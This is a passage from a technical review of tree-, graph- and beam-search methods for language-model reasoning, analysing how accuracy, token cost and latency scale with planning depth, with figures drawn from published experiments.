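Graph-of-thought search again did better than tree-of-thought search, making 31% fewer mistakes and costing 69% less. The original experiment found a larger gain in accuracy and a smaller saving, but the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, since one uses medians and the other means, and the settings differed. Lucky settings probably do not explain the gap in accuracy, because when Fricke and colleagues tuned both searches without letting the cost rise, the graph averaged 12.1 mistakes and the tree 18.2. Even so, the graph search still made about one mistake for every ten digits, which is poor for sorting.

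Graph-of-thought search had no clear lead in quality on document merging. *Position* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites scores out of ten of 6.5 for a chain of thought, 7.7 for a tree and 7.6 for a graph. The chain used about 3,200 tokens, the tree 51,500 and the graph 27,700. The graph thus nearly matched the tree's score with little more than half the tokens, but it used nearly nine times as many tokens as the chain to score 1.1 points higher.

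Newer models sort better than older ones, even without a graph. Herbold (2025) tested seven models in *SortBench* and found that o3-mini, a reasoning model, was very capable at sorting in general, but all seven dropped items from long lists and added new ones.

### Latency and volume

Besta and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for merging. They define latency as the number of steps from the start to the final thought. The volume of a thought is the number of earlier thoughts from which a path leads to it, and so the number that could have influenced it. With N thoughts in total and a branching factor of k, they compare four structures:

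| Structure | Latency | Volume of the final thought |
|---|---|---|
| One chain | N | N |
| k separate chains | N/k | N/k |
| Tree | log_k N | about log_k N |
| Tree joined to a mirrored tree that merges its leaves | about log_k N | N |

Suppose a program splits a problem in two, then splits every part in two again, and then once more. This produces 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 thoughts, and merging the last eight in pairs until one remains adds 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. The final thought is six steps from the first and can draw on all 21 others. Without the merges, a thought at the end of a branch can draw on only three others. The last thought in a chain of 22 can also draw on 21 others, but takes 21 steps to reach.

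The argument assumes that every thought takes the same time to generate. In sorting this is far from true, because a merging prompt must contain both lists and the reply must contain all their digits. For 128 digits in eight parts, with one attempt at each step, the model generates:

| Step | Thoughts | Digits in each | Digits in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort | 8 | 16 | 128 |
| First merge | 4 | 32 | 128 |
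| Second merge | 2 | 64 | 128 |
| Third merge | 1 | 128 | 128 |

That makes 512 digits, whereas 15 thoughts of 16 digits would make 240. Even with parallel calls, the program has to wait for one thought at each level, so the model must generate 16 + 32 + 64 + 128 = 240 digits one after another. A single reply that sorts the entire list needs only 128. In this example, the graph therefore takes longer than a direct answer, even before counting the split and the repairs.

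Fricke and colleagues found that the graph can still be faster than a tree that rewrites the whole list at every step. But parallel calls helped the tree more, cutting the graph's lead from 43% to 23%.

The assumption is more realistic when merged results stay short. In keyword counting, merging two tables of country counts may produce a table hardly longer than either. But volume only counts the thoughts that could have contributed, and doesn't measure how much of their content survives. If each merge condenses two pages into one, the final thought has a path from every earlier thought but lacks most of their content.

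Splitting a task very finely also adds overhead. The input for each part gets shorter, but every prompt still contains instructions and worked examples, which soon make up most of its length. Besta and colleagues reduced this overhead in keyword counting by shortening the examples along with the parts.

### When merging fails

A split-and-merge plan can lose quality in three ways. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, write the share of the ideal score that the whole system achieves as a product:

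ρ_system = ρ_task × ρ_agg × ρ_model

The first factor, ρ_task, is the share of the ideal score that an ideal merger could reach from perfect solutions to the parts. It falls below 1 when the parts leave out something the whole requires. The second, ρ_agg, is the actual merger's score divided by the ideal merger's, again on perfect parts. The third, ρ_model, is the share of the actual merger's score that remains when the parts contain errors. If the factors are 0.9, 0.95 and 0.8, the system reaches their product, about 68% of the ideal score.

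Careful instructions can sometimes repair the first factor. Suppose a long list is split into parts to find its second-smallest number. Asking for the second-smallest number in each part can miss the answer, because it may be the smallest number in its part. Asking for the two smallest numbers in each part ensures that the answer is among those returned.

In other tasks, no short summary of the parts is enough. Xu and colleagues tested five models on texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Splitting the text matched or beat a single prompt, or came close, on number finding, question answering and summarization, where the models' errors grew quickly with the length of the text. It did badly when the model had to name a masked character in a long script, because the clues depend on one another across the whole dialogue. Overlapping neighboring parts by 1,000 tokens gave only small and inconsistent gains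 with the one model tested. A better model would not solve this problem either, because ρ_task is defined on the assumption that every part is already perfect.

These were reading tasks, but plans are exposed to the same loss because their steps usually change the conditions for other steps. A small Blocksworld problem, known in classical planning as the Sussman anomaly, shows how. Block C is on block A, and block B is on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. Splitting the goal into its two conditions gives two short plans:

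- To get A onto B, move C to the table and put A on B.
- To get B onto C, put B on C.

Each plan is correct for its own condition, so an evaluator that scores the parts separately would give both the top score. But running one plan after the other fails in either order. After the first plan, A is on top of B, so B cannot be moved. After the second, B and C are on top of A, so the program must undo that plan to reach A. The solution interleaves the two plans by moving C to the table, putting B on C, and then putting A on B. The merging step has to plan the whole task again to find this solution.

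Besta and colleagues recommend their method for tasks that divide naturally into subtasks that can be solved separately. They suggest it could also help language models plan, but none of their four test tasks was a planning problem.

Errors in the parts can carry into the merged result even when the parts are independent. In sorting, the merging prompt contains the two sorted halves but not the original list, so a digit lost from one half is also missing from the prompt. The repair step can recover the digit only because its prompt includes the original input.

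The risk grows with the number of parts. If each part is correct with probability q, all n are correct with probability qⁿ. For the 32-digit task, *ARIES* (Gimenes, Cao and colleagues, 2025) estimated that one attempt at sorting a part succeeded 57% of the time. At that rate, eight parts would all be correct only 1% of the time. If the model made five independent attempts at each part and code picked the best, all eight would be correct 89% of the time. Real attempts are less independent than this calculation assumes. In the printed run, all four failed attempts at each half had lost the same digit. If a model judges the attempts, it may also pick a wrong one, which then goes into every later merge.

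### Letting a model choose the operations

Another limit is the fixed plan, which someone has to design for each type of task. Fricke and colleagues built software in which an operation can add or remove later operations during the run. An operation may rearrange only later operations that depend on it alone, so that parallel operations don't interfere with each other. The methods they tested with this software included ProbTree, in which a language model breaks each question into its own tree of subquestions. However, they left fully automatic methods to others.

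ARIES, a system by Gimenes and colleagues, uses a language model in two roles, as policy agent and reasoning agent. The policy agent receives a text description of the graph and the actions taken so far, then selects the next operation and the thoughts to apply it to. It can split the problem, solve a part, repair a thought, remove thoughts or merge them. The reasoning agent carries out the operation. Because the policy agent's choice of operation varied from call to call, the program sampled five choices each time and used the most common.

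For comparison, they tuned fixed plans with an automatic search over settings such as the number of attempts at each step. They took the best settings from three stages of the tuning, which weighed errors against the number of model calls, so later settings were not always more accurate. With Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model, the mean number of sorting errors was:

| Digits | One direct prompt | Best of the three fixed plans | ARIES |
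|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 64 | 5.07 | 2.22 | 9.15 |
| 128 | 12.75 | 12.65 | 32.74 |

ARIES had the lowest error on the shortest lists, where it needed 20 calls and no tuning. Tuning the fixed plans took between 825 and 3,300 calls. On longer lists, which need more rounds of merging, ARIES made more errors than the best fixed plan: 4.1 times as many on 64-digit lists and 2.6 times as many on 128-digit lists. It also did much worse than a single direct prompt.

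Gimenes and colleagues attribute most of the policy agent's errors to merging, which accounted for 86% of them with 64 digits and 68% with 128. In the 32-digit task, merges succeeded 60% of the time and repairs only 12%.

Unreliable merging may not be the whole explanation. In set intersection with 32 elements, every merge succeeded, and ARIES had a mean error of 0.03, close to the best fixed plan's zero. With 128 elements, its error was 4.62, while the fixed plans ranged from 0 to 2.54. Unless merging also became unreliable on larger sets, the model must have chosen its operations less well as the graph grew. Model size also mattered, since ARIES did worse than all three fixed plans in both tasks, even at 32 elements, when the smaller Llama-3.1-70B filled both roles.

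With GPT-3.5, the graph's advantage grew with the length of the list. With the stronger Llama model, however, the best fixed plan made half as many errors as a direct prompt at 64 digits but about as many at 128.

ARIES did best on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems with test cases. It solved 89.0% of them with 5.3 calls per problem, compared with 77.4% for one direct prompt and 60.1% to 67.5% for the fixed plans. Some of its lead over the direct prompt may come from feedback, because ARIES could run the tests and revise code that failed, while the direct prompt allowed only one attempt. The fixed plans did worse than the direct prompt despite using 8 to 35 calls per problem, perhaps because splitting up a short function often doesn't help.

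## Why cost grows with planning depth

A search uses model calls, tokens, and time, and each grows at a different rate as plans get longer. Calls are the easiest to count. Tokens affect the bill more, and prompt tokens need a separate count from generated tokens because they are cheaper. Time depends on the number of sequential rounds, where a round is a group of calls that can run simultaneously because none needs another's output.

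### A full tree

A program that keeps every candidate generates k of them at the first level, k² at the second and kᵀ at the last. The total is

k + k² + … + kᵀ = (kᵀ⁺¹ − k) / (k − 1)

If a tree search generates k = 5 candidates from every node and prunes none, it generates 155 candidates in total by depth 3 and 12,207,030 by depth 10. Each additional level multiplies the total by about five.

Holt, Pouplin and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents*, turn this count into calls and tokens. Before each action, their agent looks D steps ahead, using a language model in three roles. One type of call proposes up to k actions from a state, another predicts the result of an action, and another estimates the value of the states at the end of the lookahead. With k = 5, choosing a single action takes:

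| Type of call | Number of calls | D = 3 | D = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose actions | 1 + k + … + kᴰ⁻¹ | 31 | 2,441,406 |
| Predict a result | k + k² + … + kᴰ | 155 | 12,207,030 |
| Estimate a value | kᴰ | 125 | 9,765,625 |
| Total | | 311 | 24,414,061 |

The number of prompt tokens is each count multiplied by the average prompt length for that type of call, summed over the three types. The program also stores replies and reuses them when the same input recurs. Holt and colleagues found that this cut the effective cost of predictions to about 60%. Looking one fewer step ahead would save more, cutting the cost to about 20%.

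The formula gives an upper limit, and actual use can grow more slowly. In a small grid world, Holt and colleagues' baseline tree-of-thought agent used less than ten times as many tokens per action at depth 5 as at depth 1. Even a full tree with only two branches per state would have grown 31-fold.

Their own agent normally looked three steps ahead with four branches per state, which takes up to 169 calls. After each action, it planned again from the new state, so a task with 30 actions would need up to about 5,000 calls, and one with 60 actions would need twice as many. The number of calls grows exponentially with the lookahead but only in proportion to the length of the task. Because the agent searches only three steps ahead, it depends on its value estimates for anything beyond that.

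### Searches that skip most of the tree

Beam search generates k candidates from the problem and then k from each state it keeps. Li (2025), in *Chain-in-Tree*, writes the total as

C(T) = Σ k · min(b, kᵗ), with t running from 0 to T − 1

If the search generates k = 5 candidates from each state and keeps the best b = 5 at each level, the first level has 5 candidates and every later level has 25. The total is 55 candidates at depth 3, 230 at depth 10 and 480 at depth 20, so doubling the depth roughly doubles the number of candidates.

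The number of calls also depends on the prompts. If the generator lists five proposals in one reply, a search of depth 10 needs 46 generator calls, one for the problem and one for each of the five states kept at each of the first nine levels. Sampling every candidate separately takes 230 calls. Scoring each candidate once adds 230 more. Sampling three labels per candidate, as Yao and colleagues did in the Game of 24, adds 690 instead.

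The number of states that depth-first search expands depends on how quickly the evaluator rejects mistakes. If the first branch succeeds, the search generates only k candidates at each level, which is 50 in total for k = 5 and depth 10. After a wrong step, it explores every state below that step that scores above the threshold. Suppose each wrong state passes with probability f, independently of the others, so an average of kf successors survive from each state expanded. With k = 5 and f = 0.1, the search expands about two states on average after a bad first step before it leaves the branch. With f = 0.4, the average number of surviving states doubles at every level, and the same mistake leads to an average of 511 expanded states at depth 10 and 524,287 at depth 20. A step limit caps this number, but the search may then stop before it has left the bad branch.

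Monte Carlo tree search usually has a budget of N iterations, so it can expand at most N distinct states. Li counts k generator calls for each expanded state. With N = 50 and k = 5, the search generates at most 250 candidates, however long the plan is. The simulation phase takes more computation as depth increases, because each simulation continues from a new state to the end of a solution. If it adds one thought at a time, 50 iterations add at most 450 thoughts at depth 10 and 950 at depth 20. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) avoid these simulations by training a network to score new states directly.

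For k = 5, the searches compare as follows:

| Search | Candidates, depth 3 | Candidates, depth 10 | Candidates, depth 20 | Rounds, depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full tree | 155 | 12,207,030 | about 119 trillion | 20 |
| Beam, b = 5 | 55 | 230 | 480 | 20 |
| Depth-first, no backtracking | 15 | 50 | 100 | 20 |
| Depth-first, worst case | 155 | 12,207,030 | about 119 trillion | about 4.9 million |
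| Monte Carlo, 50 iterations, no simulation | up to 155 | up to 250 | up to 250 | up to 100 |

The round counts assume unlimited parallel capacity, with one round to generate candidates and another to score them. Full tree search and beam search then take equally long, because both can process a whole level at once. Depth-first and Monte Carlo searches can't do this, because their next step depends on the latest scores.

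A fixed budget covers a smaller share of the tree as depth grows. With a branching factor of 5, 50 iterations are enough to expand all 31 non-leaf states in a tree of depth 3, but a tree of depth 10 has 2,441,406 such states.

### Resending the path

The number of tokens grows faster than the number of calls when each prompt contains all the thoughts chosen so far. Suppose every thought is 100 tokens long and the program makes one generator call per candidate. At level t, each prompt contains t − 1 earlier thoughts. With 25 candidates at every level after the first, the earlier thoughts take up

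25 × 100 × (1 + 2 + … + (T − 1)) = 2,500 × T(T − 1) / 2

prompt tokens. This is 112,500 at depth 10 and 475,000 at depth 20, so doubling the depth roughly quadruples the total. These figures exclude the problem statement, which also appears in every prompt but adds only a fixed amount per call. They exclude the evaluator too. Scoring each candidate once would add 135,500 tokens at depth 10.

The cost of generated tokens grows only in proportion to depth, so prompt tokens eventually dominate the bill. At GPT-6 Astra's October 2026 prices, the generator calls cost:

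| | Depth 10 | Depth 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated tokens | 23,000 | 48,000 |
| Price of generated tokens | $1.15 | $2.40 |
| Prompt tokens for earlier thoughts | 112,500 | 475,000 |
| Price without caching | $1.13 | $4.75 |
| Price if every one came from the cache | $0.11 | $0.48 |

Earlier thoughts become the larger expense after about 10 steps without caching, or about 100 with perfect caching. Caching therefore makes the quadratic term ten times cheaper, but the term still grows with the square of the number of steps. Caching also doesn't change the number of calls, generated tokens or rounds, and the hardware must still read the stored data for the whole path to generate each new token.

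Real searches save less than the figure in the last row, because a new thought is not in the cache the first time it appears in a prompt. Caching also works only for text at the beginning of a prompt, so if the generator and evaluator prompts open with different instructions, neither can reuse the path cached for the other. Putting the problem and the path first and the instructions last helps.

Listing all five proposals in one reply cuts prompt tokens by a factor of five, to 22,500 at depth 10, but the growth is still quadratic. The quadratic growth disappears only if the program can replace the path with a description of fixed size. In the Game of 24, for example, the generator needs only the remaining numbers. For tasks that can't be summarized this way, Holt and colleagues cap the length of every prompt and shorten the history first when a prompt exceeds the cap, which risks dropping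 something that matters later.

### The chance of keeping the right branch

Beam search needs so little compute because it discards nearly every path, returning at most five of the 9,765,625 possible end states at depth 10. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) points out that a continuation survives only if its cumulative score stays competitive at every depth. That paper uses beams over single tokens, but the same applies to thoughts. According to *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026), the search prunes the best path at a given level if at least b other candidates score as high or higher.

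Suppose that only one branch leads to a solution, and that it survives each level with probability s. It then survives all T levels with probability sᵀ. If the program can rerun the search independently and recognize a correct answer with an exact goal test, it needs 1/sᵀ runs on average:

| Survival per level (s) | Success, depth 10 | Average runs | Success, depth 20 | Average runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
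| 0.99 | 90% | 1.1 | 82% | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 2.9 | 12% | 8.2 |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 35 | 0.08% | 1,253 |

Each run at depth 20 generates 480 candidates, so the expected total is about 4,000 candidates at s = 0.9 and about 600,000 at s = 0.7. With a beam, the number of searches needed for a solution grows exponentially with depth, rather than the size of each search. The total number of candidates now grows by a factor of about 1/s per level instead of k. Even at s = 0.7, it is far smaller than the 119 trillion candidates in the full tree. The reruns can run in parallel, so they need not take more rounds.

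Without a goal test, more runs would not necessarily help, because the program couldn't tell which one had succeeded.

### What the survival rate depends on

The calculation holds s constant regardless of plan depth, but a program can raise s by using more compute at each level. The right thought survives a level only if the generator proposes it and the evaluator keeps it. If each sample is right with probability p = 0.3, at least one of five independent samples is right 83% of the time, so even with a perfect evaluator, a 20-step search would need about 40 runs on average to succeed.

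Sampling more candidates per state quickly raises the chance of success. To succeed 90% of the time with a perfect evaluator, the program needs 15 candidates per state at depth 20 and only 22 at depth 200. Cost then grows only slightly faster than in proportion to depth, rather than exponentially. However, this depends on the right thought having a reasonable probability at every step. If p is 0.001 at even one step, 22 samples will nearly always miss the right thought.

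A wider beam can also compensate for random errors by the evaluator. Suppose the generator always proposes the right thought, and each wrong candidate has an independent 10% chance of scoring higher than the right one. With k = 5 thoughts per state and a beam width of b = 5, there are 24 wrong candidates at each level, and the right state is dropped if at least five of them score higher. The chance of this is 8.5% per level, so the right state has a 17% chance of surviving 20 levels. Doubling the beam width raises the number of wrong candidates to 49, but ten must now score higher for the right state to be dropped. Its chance of surviving 20 levels rises to 65%, for about twice the compute per run.

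*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* gives a more general version of this argument. At depth t, the expected number of rivals that score at least as high as the best path is at most c^t, where c is a constant. If the model favors the best path by a large enough margin and the scores contain little enough noise, c is less than 1 and such rivals become rarer with depth. Experiments would have to show whether a real evaluator meets these conditions.

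### Several solutions and repeated errors

Many tasks have more than one solution, and the beam only has to keep one of them. Suppose each of the five states in a beam has an independent 70% chance of still being solvable. The chance that at least one is solvable is 99.8% at each level, and about 95% over 20 levels. But if there are only two separate routes to a solution, the second at most doubles the chance of success, from 0.08% to 0.16%.

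However, states in a beam are rarely independent, because they often share most of their thoughts and the same evaluator scores them all. If the evaluator consistently scores a plausible but wrong approach above the alternatives, versions of that approach can fill all five places, and widening the beam mostly adds more of them.

Errors can also repeat from one run to the next. Suppose the survival rate s is 0.99 for half of all problems and 0.7 for the other half. The average, 0.845, would suggest a 3.4% success rate at depth 20 and about 29 runs per problem. The actual success rate would be 41%, because the search solves most of the easier problems at the first attempt. But the average number of runs would be 627, nearly all of them on the harder half. Using an average survival rate can therefore underestimate how often single runs succeed and greatly overestimate how much reruns help.

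In the extreme case, a program that uses temperature zero throughout may make the same mistake in every run. GPT-4 had a milder version of this problem on the Game of 24, where 100 chains of thought solved half as many games as 100 independent chains would have.

### Backtracking

A search that can return to an earlier state doesn't have to start over after each mistake. How much this saves depends on how soon the program detects the mistake. Suppose each step has a probability s = 0.7 of being correct, and a reliable check is possible after every five steps. Each five-step segment succeeds 17% of the time, so it takes about six attempts. Completing four segments takes about 119 steps, compared with about 25,000 if the program can only check the answer after 20 steps. With regular checks, the number of steps grows exponentially with the distance between checks and in proportion to the number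 of segments.

Going back a single step may not be enough, because the model can go wrong before the error becomes visible. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) tested backtracking on prefixes after which a trained language model had produced a wrong token. When the model continued from these prefixes, it completed 33.1% correctly. Removing one token first raised this to 36.6%, removing four to 59.1%, and removing eight to 79.0%. The researchers already knew where the errors were, so the test measures the benefit of backtracking once a program has detected a problem.

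A program usually has to rely on an imperfect evaluator to detect a wrong branch. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) shows that evaluator errors that look harmless at each step can build up during generation and ruin the result. Its algorithm, VGB, moves randomly through the tree, usually guided by the model's probabilities and the evaluator's scores, and can step back as well as forward. The paper proves that this makes it more robust to evaluator errors than standard methods. Even with this guarantee, the search needs an informative evaluator to detect that it is in the wrong part of the tree.

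Levin tree search is guided only by the generator's probabilities. It backtracks systematically and can eventually visit every part of the tree, so it will reach the solution, but it may expand many states first if the path is improbable. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (2018) proves an upper limit on the number of states expanded, based on the solution's depth divided by its probability. If the model gives each of 20 correct steps a probability of 0.7, the limit is roughly 25,000 states. Sampling complete chains until one is correct would also take about 25,000 thoughts on average. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) proves a lower limit too, which also depends on the tree's shape, so the large number is not just the result of a loose upper limit.

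### Larger thoughts

Making each thought longer also reduces the number of levels. Ugadiarov and colleagues treat a whole line of text as one action and note that this makes the tree shallower but increases its branching factor.

Doubling the length of each thought halves the number of levels, but if each longer thought survives with probability s², the overall chance of survival stays the same, because (s²)ᵀᐟ² = sᵀ. Longer thoughts are also harder to generate correctly. If each original thought is right with probability p = 0.3, a sample gets two in a row right with probability only 0.09. A search that keeps one state, has a perfect evaluator and samples five 100-token thoughts at each of two levels finds both right thoughts 69% of the time and generates 1,000 tokens. To do as well with 200-token thoughts, it needs 13 samples, or 2,600 tokens. In the limit, each thought is a complete solution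 and the search becomes repeated sampling.

Longer thoughts can still be worthwhile when the evaluator is the weaker part, because they leave it fewer decisions to make. If it keeps the right branch 90% of the time at each decision, the branch survives 20 decisions 12% of the time and 10 decisions 35% of the time. This assumes that the evaluator judges long thoughts as accurately as short ones. That seems likely when short thoughts are too incomplete to judge, but unlikely when errors are harder to spot in long ones.

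Using fewer, longer thoughts also saves prompt tokens. In the earlier example, dividing a 2,000-token solution into 20 thoughts required 475,000 prompt tokens for the path. Dividing it into 10 thoughts of 200 tokens requires 225,000, with almost the same number of generated tokens.

### How accurate a heuristic has to be

Researchers in classical search studied how heuristic errors affect search effort long before language models. *Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees* (2021) gives the example of a binary tree with one solution placed at random at depth d. A search with perfect guidance expands the d + 1 states on the path to the solution. Without that guidance, the paper's limit on expansions is (d + 1) · 2ᵈ⁺¹. At depth 20, the two figures are 21 and about 44 million.

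The amount of search between these extremes depends on how the heuristic's error grows with distance. Suppose A* searches a tree with a single goal and reversible moves. Leaving the solution path for m steps and coming back adds 2m steps to the plan. If the heuristic underestimates the remaining distance by e, a wrong branch looks as good as the right one for about e/2 steps.

If the error e in the estimated remaining distance is constant, the search explores at most a fixed number of unnecessary states at each step of the solution, so the total is proportional to depth. But if e is 20% of the remaining distance, the search can follow wrong branches for around ten steps near the start of a 100-step problem. With five successors per state, each of these branches can contain millions of states.

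*How Good is Almost Perfect?* (Helmert and Röger, 2008) summarizes earlier results on how many states A* expands. In 1977, Pohl proved that the number is proportional to depth if the heuristic's error is constant, and Gaschnig showed that it is polynomial if the error grows with the logarithm of the distance to the goal. Judea Pearl's 1984 book extended essentially the same limits from the worst case to the average case. These results assume a single goal and no transpositions, which occur when different sequences of actions lead to the same state. Pohl's result also requires a constant branching factor.

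Planning tasks usually violate these assumptions. Helmert and Röger studied A* with a heuristic that is never wrong by more than a small constant. In one task, called Gripper, a robot with two arms carries balls from one room to another. Because it can take the balls in any order, a huge number of states lie on some shortest plan, and A* must consider them all to prove that no shorter plan exists. In an earlier version of the paper, Helmert and Röger (2007) counted the states that A* must expand when the heuristic is wrong by just one step:

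| Balls | Steps in the shortest plan | States expanded |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 125 |
| 6 | 17 | 925 |
| 8 | 23 | 5,885 |
| 10 | 29 | 34,301 |
| 12 | 35 | 188,413 |
| 14 | 41 | 991,229 |
| 16 | 47 | 5,046,269 |

Each count is about half of all reachable states. If the heuristic is off by three steps, A* must expand nearly all of them and has no real advantage over a search without a heuristic. Blocksworld can be just as bad, since moving the top block of a 15-block tower to the bottom requires A* to expand more than 103 million states when the heuristic is off by one step.

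Real heuristics are much less accurate than this. *Accuracy of Admissible Heuristic Functions in Selected Planning Domains* (Helmert and Mattmüller, 2008) found that the better heuristics it analyzed usually give estimates proportional to the true cost, while others can underestimate it by arbitrarily large factors.

These results apply to searches that use an admissible heuristic and guarantee the shortest plan. Tree-of-thought search does neither, so the results do not show that its computation must grow exponentially. Planners that accept any valid plan can be much faster. One such planner, FF, solved all 20 standard Gripper tasks in a few milliseconds, while two leading optimal planners solved no more than eight within reasonable time and memory limits.

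Gripper has many good paths, which slows A* down but helps a beam search. If the robot can pick up almost any ball next, dropping most of the candidates does little harm. The survival argument therefore matters most for tasks with few solutions, whereas the theoretical results for A* are worst when many solutions are equally short.

In both cases, a slightly better evaluator may not be enough. Helmert and Röger suggest looking for other savings, for example by exploiting symmetry. A planner that treats the balls in Gripper as interchangeable can solve tasks of any size in polynomial time. A tree-of-thought program could save work in the same way if it could reliably detect duplicate states.

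## Measured costs and ways to branch less

Yao and colleagues published the bill for their Game of 24 experiment, which shows what a real tree search cost in 2023. The averages per game were:

| Method | Generated tokens | Prompt tokens | Cost | Games solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, best of 100 | 1,800 | 1,000 | $0.13 | 33% |
| Chain of thought, best of 100 | 6,700 | 2,200 | $0.47 | 49% |
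| Tree search | 5,500 | 1,400 | $0.74 | 74% |

The tree search generated fewer tokens than the 100 chains but cost 57% more, and the printed token counts don't account for the difference. The appendix that reports the costs doesn't list GPT-4's prices, but $0.03 per thousand prompt tokens and $0.06 per thousand generated tokens reproduce the costs in the other two rows, and all three costs for creative writing, to within a cent. At those prices, the tree search's 5,500 generated tokens and 1,400 prompt tokens would have cost $0.37, half the printed amount. A cost of $0.74 requires about 13,700 prompt tokens, so the 1,400 is probably a misprint for 14,000.

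The larger number also fits how the methods work. All 100 chains continue the same prompt. If each had been charged separately, 2,200 prompt tokens would come to only 22 per chain, too few for the five worked examples, so the provider must have charged for one prompt and returned many samples. But a tree search needs a new prompt for every state it extends or scores. On the corrected figures, prompt tokens made up 55% of the tree's bill and 14% of the chains'.

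The two methods cost almost the same per solved game, $1.00 for the tree and $0.96 for the chains. At GPT-6 Astra's October 2026 prices, the same token counts would cost $0.41 per game for the tree and $0.36 for the chains.

The search generated 82 times as many tokens as a single chain, which took about 67. In creative writing the ratio was only about 4, because most of the tokens were in the passages themselves and the search wrote five of them. Yao and colleagues give a general range of 5 to 100 times. They also point out that their program could easily have generated fewer tokens by stopping as soon as it found a solution and by narrowing the beam when the evaluator labeled states "impossible".

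### What a fair comparison holds equal

The 100 chains reach 49% only if a goal test picks out a correct one. That is easy in the Game of 24, and the test would also let the program stop at the first correct chain instead of generating all 100. If one method in a comparison can use a goal test, the other should have it too.

The comparison also depends on the unit of cost. Yao and colleagues also plotted success against the number of nodes visited, counting each chain as one node. But a chain is a complete, unscored attempt, while a node in their tree is a single equation with three evaluator labels. Generated tokens are a better measure, though they leave out prompt tokens, which made up the larger part of the tree's bill. Comparisons by running time can differ too. Li cites a 2024 finding that tree search is often 10 to 20 times slower than simpler iterative prompting.

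Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Get Lost in the Trees*, ran four search methods and several kinds of repeated sampling with the same models and trained evaluators. They used 1,319 problems from GSM8K, which take two to eight steps, and 500 harder problems from MATH. The generator was a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model for GSM8K and a 7-billion-parameter one for MATH.

| Method | GSM8K solved | Tokens generated | MATH solved | Tokens generated |
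|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain | 65.7% | 80 | 30.2% | 250 |
| 10 chains, majority vote | 75.3% | 830 | 34.0% | 2,440 |
| 10 chains, highest score | 81.9% | 830 | 35.2% | 2,440 |
| 10 chains, vote weighted by score | 81.7% | 830 | 37.2% | 2,440 |
| A*-like search | 81.8% | 550 | 37.2% | 2,680 |
| Beam search | 82.8% | 1,550 | 37.8% | 6,500 |
| Best-first search | 82.4% | 2,470 | 38.2% | 6,510 |
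| Monte Carlo tree search | 83.8% | 10,700 | 37.4% | 59,000 |

Most of the improvement over a single chain came from sampling ten chains and using the evaluator to choose. On MATH, Monte Carlo tree search generated 24 times as many tokens as the weighted vote and solved one more problem out of 500. Best-first search solved five more with 2.7 times as many tokens. Only the A*-like search clearly saved tokens, matching the best of ten chains on GSM8K with a third fewer tokens.

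These counts probably make the searches look more efficient than they are. The GSM8K evaluator outputs a number instead of text, so counting generated tokens leaves out its computation. A search runs the evaluator after every step, while choosing among complete chains takes only one evaluation per chain.

A budget can also go toward revising a single answer or running the search on a cheaper model. In Yao and colleagues' creative-writing task, GPT-4 rated the tree's passages 7.56 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.93 for chain of thought. Writing one passage directly and revising it up to five times scored 7.67. Tree search with GPT-3.5 scored 6.62, better than GPT-4's direct answers at 6.19 but below its chains of thought.

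### Two kinds of saving

Several later methods are designed to keep the benefit of a tree with less branching. In a beam search, halving the work at each level only halves the total work, whatever the depth. In a full tree, reducing the number of branches per state lowers the base of the exponential, which saves more work the deeper the tree is. Making the right branch more likely to survive each level can also slow the growth in reruns.

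### Branching only at uncertain steps

Many steps in a solution are routine. After the model writes that Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day and that she uses 7, subtraction is almost the only reasonable next step. Chain-in-Tree, the method in Li's paper, tries to detect such steps and continue without branching.

In the simplest version, the generator produces one candidate step, and a judge, which may be the same model, rates how necessary the step is, from 1 (optional) to 4 (must come next). If the rating is high enough, the program adds the step without branching. Otherwise, it generates the remaining k − 1 candidates and branches as usual. A second version samples several candidates, uses a model to group those with the same meaning, and continues without branching if at least half fall into the same group.

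Li proves that the first version never needs more generator calls than the original search. A beam search with k = 5 and b = 5 generates 4 + 5 + 5 × 25 = 134 candidates instead of 230 if it can treat the first four of ten steps as routine, and 288 instead of 480 if it can treat the first eight of twenty as routine. Both reductions are about 40%, so for a beam the method changes only the constant factor. In a full tree of depth 10 with five branches per state, skipping the branching at half the levels would cut the number of end states from 9,765,625 to 3,125. That number would still grow exponentially with depth, but by an average factor of about 2.2 per level instead of 5.

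Li tested the method on 100 problems from GSM8K and 100 from MATH. The table gives the results of the version that rates one candidate:

| Search | Generator and judge | Problems | One chain | Search alone | With Chain-in-Tree | Running time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | Qwen3-32B for both | GSM8K | 96% | 98% | 97% | 77% |
| Beam | Qwen3-32B for both | MATH | 79% | 87% | 86% | 78% |
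| Monte Carlo | Qwen3-32B for both | MATH | 79% | 87% | 88% | 82% |
| Beam | LLaMA3-8B for both | GSM8K | 68% | 79% | 73% | 73% |
| Beam | LLaMA3-8B for both | MATH | 34% | 39% | 27% | 69% |
| Beam | LLaMA3-8B, judged by Qwen3-32B | MATH | 34% | 39% | 36% | 40% |

With the larger model, the search lost almost no accuracy and ran in about a fifth of the time. With the smaller model as its own judge, it scored seven points lower on MATH than a single chain, although on 100 problems that gap could be chance. Li suggests that weak judges rate too many steps as necessary, so the search stops exploring too early. The better judge recovered most of the accuracy but reduced the saving to 40%, well below the 75–85% that the paper's abstract gives for this version.

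The version that groups several candidates was less dependable. It used more computation than the original search in one or four of the 14 settings, depending on how it grouped them. In the worst case, it took 63% longer to run. A few problems with unusually deep or wide trees caused most of the excess. Li's proof compares searches of equal depth, so it doesn't cover cases where the changed search takes more steps than the original.

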